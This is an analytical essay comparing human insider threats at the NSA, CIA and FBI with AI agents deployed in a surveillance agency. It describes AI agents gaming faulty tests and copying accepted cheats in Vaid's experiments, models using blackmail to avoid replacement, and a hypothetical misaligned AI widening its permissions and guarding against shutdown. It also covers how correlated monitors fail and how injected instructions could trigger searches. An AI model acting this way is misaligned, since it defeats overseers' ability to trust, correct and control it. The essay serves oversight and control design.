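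## Where does the comparison between a human insider and an AI hold?

The comparison between a human insider and an AI is strongest on access. A hijacked model can do whatever its account permits, and so can a jealous analyst or a contractor who has decided to leak. The comparison is weaker where the human cases depended on how much one person could read, the fear of being caught, or a colleague's independent judgment. An AI should also be easier to control than a person in some respects. Writers on AI risk disagree about which of these differences matters most, and they would expect different problems inside a surveillance agency.

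### Permissions and the pressure to widen them

An account determines what its user can reach, whether the user is a person or an AI. An agent given Teixeira's account would have had his excess permissions and any forgotten administrator powers, along with access to any misfiled drafts. An agency can therefore learn a good deal about the risk by listing what the agent's account could open, even before it chooses a model.

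That list shows only the minimum that a person or an AI could reach. Snowden borrowed a colleague's credentials, and a model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos may not need to borrow any.

Organisations also face pressure to widen access for both human insiders and AI. The 9/11 Commission wanted analysts to connect facts across agencies, and the NSA's count of privileged users rose for almost three years after its re-enrolment in 2013. When an AI agent is refused a request, its work may stop, and the easiest fix is to grant another permission. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a similar "ever-present temptation" to let AI complete larger tasks from start to finish in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), though they expect the resulting risks to discourage organisations from going too far. The agencies' record with human accounts suggests that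 such discouragement can come late. The CIA knew about breaches elsewhere but still left its developers' network poorly protected until its tools were stolen.

### Reading 1.5 million documents

Snowden probably did not know what was in everything he copied. At one document a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, a person would need about 12.5 years to read 1.5 million documents. A thousand instances of an AI model sharing the work, each taking ten seconds per document, would finish in a little over four hours. These speeds are illustrative, but the gap is wide enough that other plausible speeds would support the same conclusion. A human thief has to choose what to read or hand the collection to others, as Snowden did, while an AI could read all of it looking for one name.

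A model that reads every document can still misjudge some of them. If it misjudged one in 100, it would make 15,000 mistakes. Checking those documents at one a minute would take a person 250 hours, even if somebody had already picked them out. That error rate is acceptable to someone who wants a general picture of an agency's work, but not to someone trying to identify a secret source.

An agency could restore some of the old limit by capping how many documents an agent may open. At 500 a day, an agent would need more than eight years to open 1.5 million. The cap would have to cover all copies of the agent together, because 1,000 copies with separate allowances of 500 would finish in three days. A cap would also defeat much of the purpose of buying the software. If the agent's job is to read in bulk, bulk reading will look normal, as Snowden's large transfers did.

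The same speed could also help overseers. Human auditors at the NSA reviewed only some searches, but software could read the justification for every one. Like human auditors, it would still have trouble detecting a plausible lie.

### Confession, polygraphs and punishment

Five of the NSA's 12 known cases of deliberate misuse came to light through the employee's own disclosure or a polygraph. An agency can ask a model what it has done and compare the answer with the log, but it has no reason to expect the model to confess out of guilt or because a test is coming.

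Punishment is just as hard to apply to an AI. An employee who misuses an account can lose a career or go to prison. A developer can penalise a model during training, but Baker and colleagues found that strong penalties taught a model to hide its intention to cheat. The threat of replacement can make a model behave worse, since it was one reason models attempted blackmail in Anthropic's experiment.

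This loss is smaller than it appears, because the agencies rarely punished offenders. Ellard recorded no prosecutions, and most of the civilian offenders left before anyone imposed a final penalty. An agency can also still punish the people around an AI, such as the analyst who gave it a task or the manager who approved its permissions. To do that, it needs a log that separates the agent's searches from the analyst's. Otherwise, an analyst who looked up a former girlfriend could blame the software, and nobody could disprove it.

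Motives also differ, since most of the offenders in Ellard's 12 cases were spying on their partners, and an AI doesn't have partners. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often an AI would misuse its access. It might do so less often, or for reasons none of those offenders had, such as finishing a task that a rule had blocked.

### Two people or two copies

Two-person control works best when the two approvers make different mistakes. Suppose each would approve an improper action one time in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve it one time in 10,000. Two copies of one model may share a blind spot, and if they always err together, both will still approve it one time in 100.

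Most pairs will fall in between. If each approver's chance of error is *p* and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the chance that both wrongly approve is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). The table uses *p* = 0.01.

| Correlation between errors | Chance that both approve | Wrong approvals per 100,000 improper requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 920 | 109 |
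| 0.5 | About 1 in 200 | 505 |
| 1 (identical) | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |

If the two approvers' errors have a correlation of even 0.1, about 11 times as many improper requests get through as if the errors were fully independent, although the second approver still stops almost nine in ten of those that the first would wrongly approve. Pairs of people have this weakness too, because colleagues who share an office, a manager and a deadline are unlikely to be fully independent. Snowden said that most auditors were friends of the analysts they checked. Two copies of a model are an extreme case of the same problem, which an agency could reduce by using models from different developers or by making one approver a person.

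Human approval is difficult at high volume. If an agent ran 10,000 searches a day and a reviewer spent one minute on each, the agency would need 21 full-time reviewers for that agent alone. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that requiring human approval of every action usually either turns the person into a "rubber stamp" or makes the system lose out to a faster but less safe one. They prefer monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens.

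Shared faults also change the pattern of misuse over time. If 1,000 employees each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of abusing their access in a given year, the agency will average about one offender a year and have at least one in roughly 63 per cent of years. If 1,000 copies of a model instead share a one-in-1,000 chance of a hidden fault that makes every copy misuse its access, the expected number of offenders is still one, but the agency will almost certainly see none, with a small chance of seeing 1,000. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for the copies than for the employees.

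### How cheating spreads among agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments to study how AI agents influence one another. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each session in each round separately, and mostly used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, including one that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit particular ones. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass instead of submitting correct code or stopping to report the fault.

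Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams that kept a shared record of their work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid's follow-up experiment suggested that the difference came from one line that only the teams received, which said the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record marked "accepted", 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

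In one experiment directly relevant to two-person control, a reviewer running on the same model as the workers read 172 cheats and approved only one. The model often cheated when it did the task but nearly always caught cheating when it reviewed, so copies of a model evidently don't always fail together. The reviewer did far better than the bottom row of the table would suggest, although it was looking for a conspicuous kind of cheat. However, the rejected work stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw it went on to cheat.

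Another experiment comes close to testing deterrence. When the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. The agents may have responded to the penalty or to the news that the cheat was no longer acceptable, but most still copied it. Vaid also trained a probe on the internal activations of a small open model, the study's nearest equivalent to a polygraph. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed, agents that had seen an accepted cheat scored 0.49. The probe detected something like permission, which is far from detecting lies.

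Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped, but mostly before the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82 per cent copied one marked "accepted".

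Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. Choosing a model by its developer would not reliably prevent cheating, though, because an earlier study by Hu and colleagues found that another Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid's experiments are also limited, because the researcher planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

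In a surveillance agency, the equivalent of an accepted cheat might be an improper search that the system allowed. If AI agents could see one another's past searches and justifications, they might copy a bad one. This is an inference from programming tasks, and nobody has published a test of it on intercepted data. The human cases offer little guidance, because Ellard did not describe any offender as learning from another.

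Two other cases suggest that the effect isn't limited to Vaid's set-up. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a team of agents that wrote mathematical proofs. One of them found a flaw in the grading software, and the platform automatically added every accepted proof, including false ones, to a library the other agents used. The agents "solved" the last 34 problems in 27 minutes, according to tbreak, while about 24 per cent warned their peers, filed complaints or otherwise resisted. Those that resisted had no way to stop the cheating.

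In the second case, OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop this. The foundation cautions that agents probably came across the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged misconduct more than they caused it. Teixeira's unit showed that human colleagues don't reliably report misconduct either.

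### Where an AI is easier to control

Unlike a human analyst, a model can be copied, so an agency can test 1,000 copies with the same tempting file and change one detail at a time to find out what sets off bad behaviour. But testing a model alone can miss how it behaves in a team. In Vaid's results, gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7 per cent of trials alone and 94 per cent in a team, so an agency that had only tested it alone might have been unprepared. Vaid therefore recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during evaluations.

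Logs can also be far more complete for an AI agent than for a person. No log could record what Snowden remembered of the documents he read on his screen. An agency can record every file an agent opens and every message it sends, then erase the agent's working memory when the task ends. In one of Vaid's experiments, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39 per cent. A restart removed most of the effect, provided that little passed from one agent to the next.

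An agent's permissions can also be much narrower than an employee's. An employee's account has to serve for months of varied work, while an agent's could cover one search and expire within the hour. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "least privilege", the principle that each user should have only the access a task requires. This suits an agent asked to summarise the calls of 555-0142, but is harder to apply to one asked to find unexpected links between the broker and everyone else, because nobody can say in advance which records will matter.

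An AI's owner can switch it off. Booz Allen began looking for Snowden about two weeks after he left for Hong Kong, whereas an agency could close an AI agent's account within seconds of an alert. Closing it would not bring back anything the agent had already sent out, and the agency might hesitate to close it if much of its daily work depended on the model. The agency would be wise to practise working without the model before an emergency.

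### An AI that seeks access for itself

Some writers think these controls will eventually fail against an AI whose aims conflict with its owner's. Their usual example is an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and which takes control of the world's resources because power helps it make more. Access to a surveillance system would be useful to such an AI for the same reason. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, accepts that limits on access are valuable while AI is close to human ability, mainly because they gain time. But the group expects AI to go well beyond that level. It points out that the CIA still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies, however good its computer security is.

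On this view, a misaligned AI in a surveillance agency would do good work while it had little access and its overseers were attentive. Later it would try to widen its permissions, learn what the overseers knew about it and guard against being replaced. The agency's databases might include information on the officials who could shut the AI down.

Anthropic's blackmail experiment gives this prediction some support, since models used a secret from the company's e-mail to avoid replacement. But the researchers had supplied both the threat and the secret. No published case shows a deployed model quietly building access to a surveillance system over months. Vaid's agents broke a rule to pass a test, which requires no plan for gaining power.

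The CIA analogy also supports the argument less than it seems to. Snowden, Martin and Teixeira all held clearances, and checking the loyalty of human insiders has not proved more reliable than limiting their access. The AI Futures Project could reply that no human insider was much more capable than the people who designed the limits. The human cases provide no evidence about insiders that capable.

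Another difficulty is that a trustworthy AI and a patient deceiver could both behave well for years. Observers can't tell them apart from the outside, so the position depends heavily on methods for examining what happens inside a model.

### A leader with a loyal AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, put more weight on the people who command the AI. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. They argue that AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle. They describe three dangers: AI staff loyal only to the head of an institution, loyalties that a developer secretly builds into a model, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

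The director of a surveillance agency might be able to misuse an AI without triggering any alarm. The director would have the authority to give the order, and the AI would carry it out within its permissions. Least privilege would offer little protection, because the director would decide the task and the access it required. Hoover needed thousands of employees to index files and watch people. A successor with obedient AI could choose targets, read their messages and prepare reports with few witnesses.

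Hoover's career supports the worry about leaders, but it also raises doubts about how much protection human staff provide. His employees carried out improper requests for decades. When a senior official refused to check a candidate's telephone records for President Johnson, the refusal lasted one night. Staff can also act as a check by telling outsiders. The NSA saw Snowden as a serious security failure, while his defenders saw him as an employee who would not keep quiet about surveillance he thought wrong. An agency staffed largely by loyal AI might have fewer thefts like Snowden's, but also fewer disclosures.

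Controlling surveillance would still not mean controlling a country, just as it did not in Athens. The coup argument depends on AI also replacing people in the police and the army, so a captured surveillance agency would be at most one part of a coup.

The threat from a leader and the threat from the AI itself can also combine. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system could very easily keep the power for itself. The same participant added that if the AI handed power to the person who gave the order, that would be some evidence that alignment was working. An aligned AI could therefore still help carry out a coup, depending on whom it is aligned with.

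### Institutions that control access

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that capabilities may grow indefinitely, but think society can prevent that growth from turning into dangerous power. Besides least privilege and monitoring, they recommend automatic cut-offs and making actions reversible. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the risk is zero. They expect organisations to test a system on less important work before giving it consequential decisions.

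They would probably predict that an AI in a surveillance agency behaves about as well as the institution around it. The likely failures would resemble those of the FBI's old search software, which included sensitive data by default and let one justification cover thousands of people. They list mass surveillance among the harms from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. An agency could cause this harm by using its new tools on more people, without a rebellious model or a coup.

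The fall in the FBI's searches about Americans is some evidence that firmer rules and reviews can change behaviour on a large scale. Less encouragingly, the NSA and the CIA were slow to control administrators' accounts. These failures were institutional, as one would expect on Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they also show how long an institution can go without basic controls.

Secrecy is the main reason to doubt that Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism extends to intelligence work. They rely partly on market pressure, regulators and public reaction to accidents, but a spy agency has no customers to lose, and the public may never hear about its failures. They leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities, so applying their view to the NSA goes further than they do. President Trump's order to supply the most advanced models without delay is also hard to reconcile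 with the slow, staged adoption they expect.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a position that is easier to defend here in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, call alignment one defence among several, and say that institutions need serious reform. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor, Narayanan and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI should not autonomously control critical systems. That would presumably rule out letting an AI change an agency's permissions or records by itself. It less clearly rules out unsupervised searches, which leave the system intact but can greatly harm the person whose messages they reveal.

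### One suspicious search

Suppose an auditor finds that an AI agent with an analyst's permissions has looked up the phone numbers of the agency's own overseers. The AI Futures Project might suspect that the agent was protecting itself. Davidson and colleagues would ask whether the director had ordered the search. Narayanan and Kapoor might first look for a vague instruction and an account that nobody had restricted. An outsider could also have planted an instruction to run the search in a message that the agency intercepted.

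The search would look the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, the auditor would need the instructions the agent received, everything it had read before the search, and any changes to its permissions. A director who had ordered the search would have good reason to delete those records, so at least one copy would have to be stored where neither the agent nor the director could alter it.
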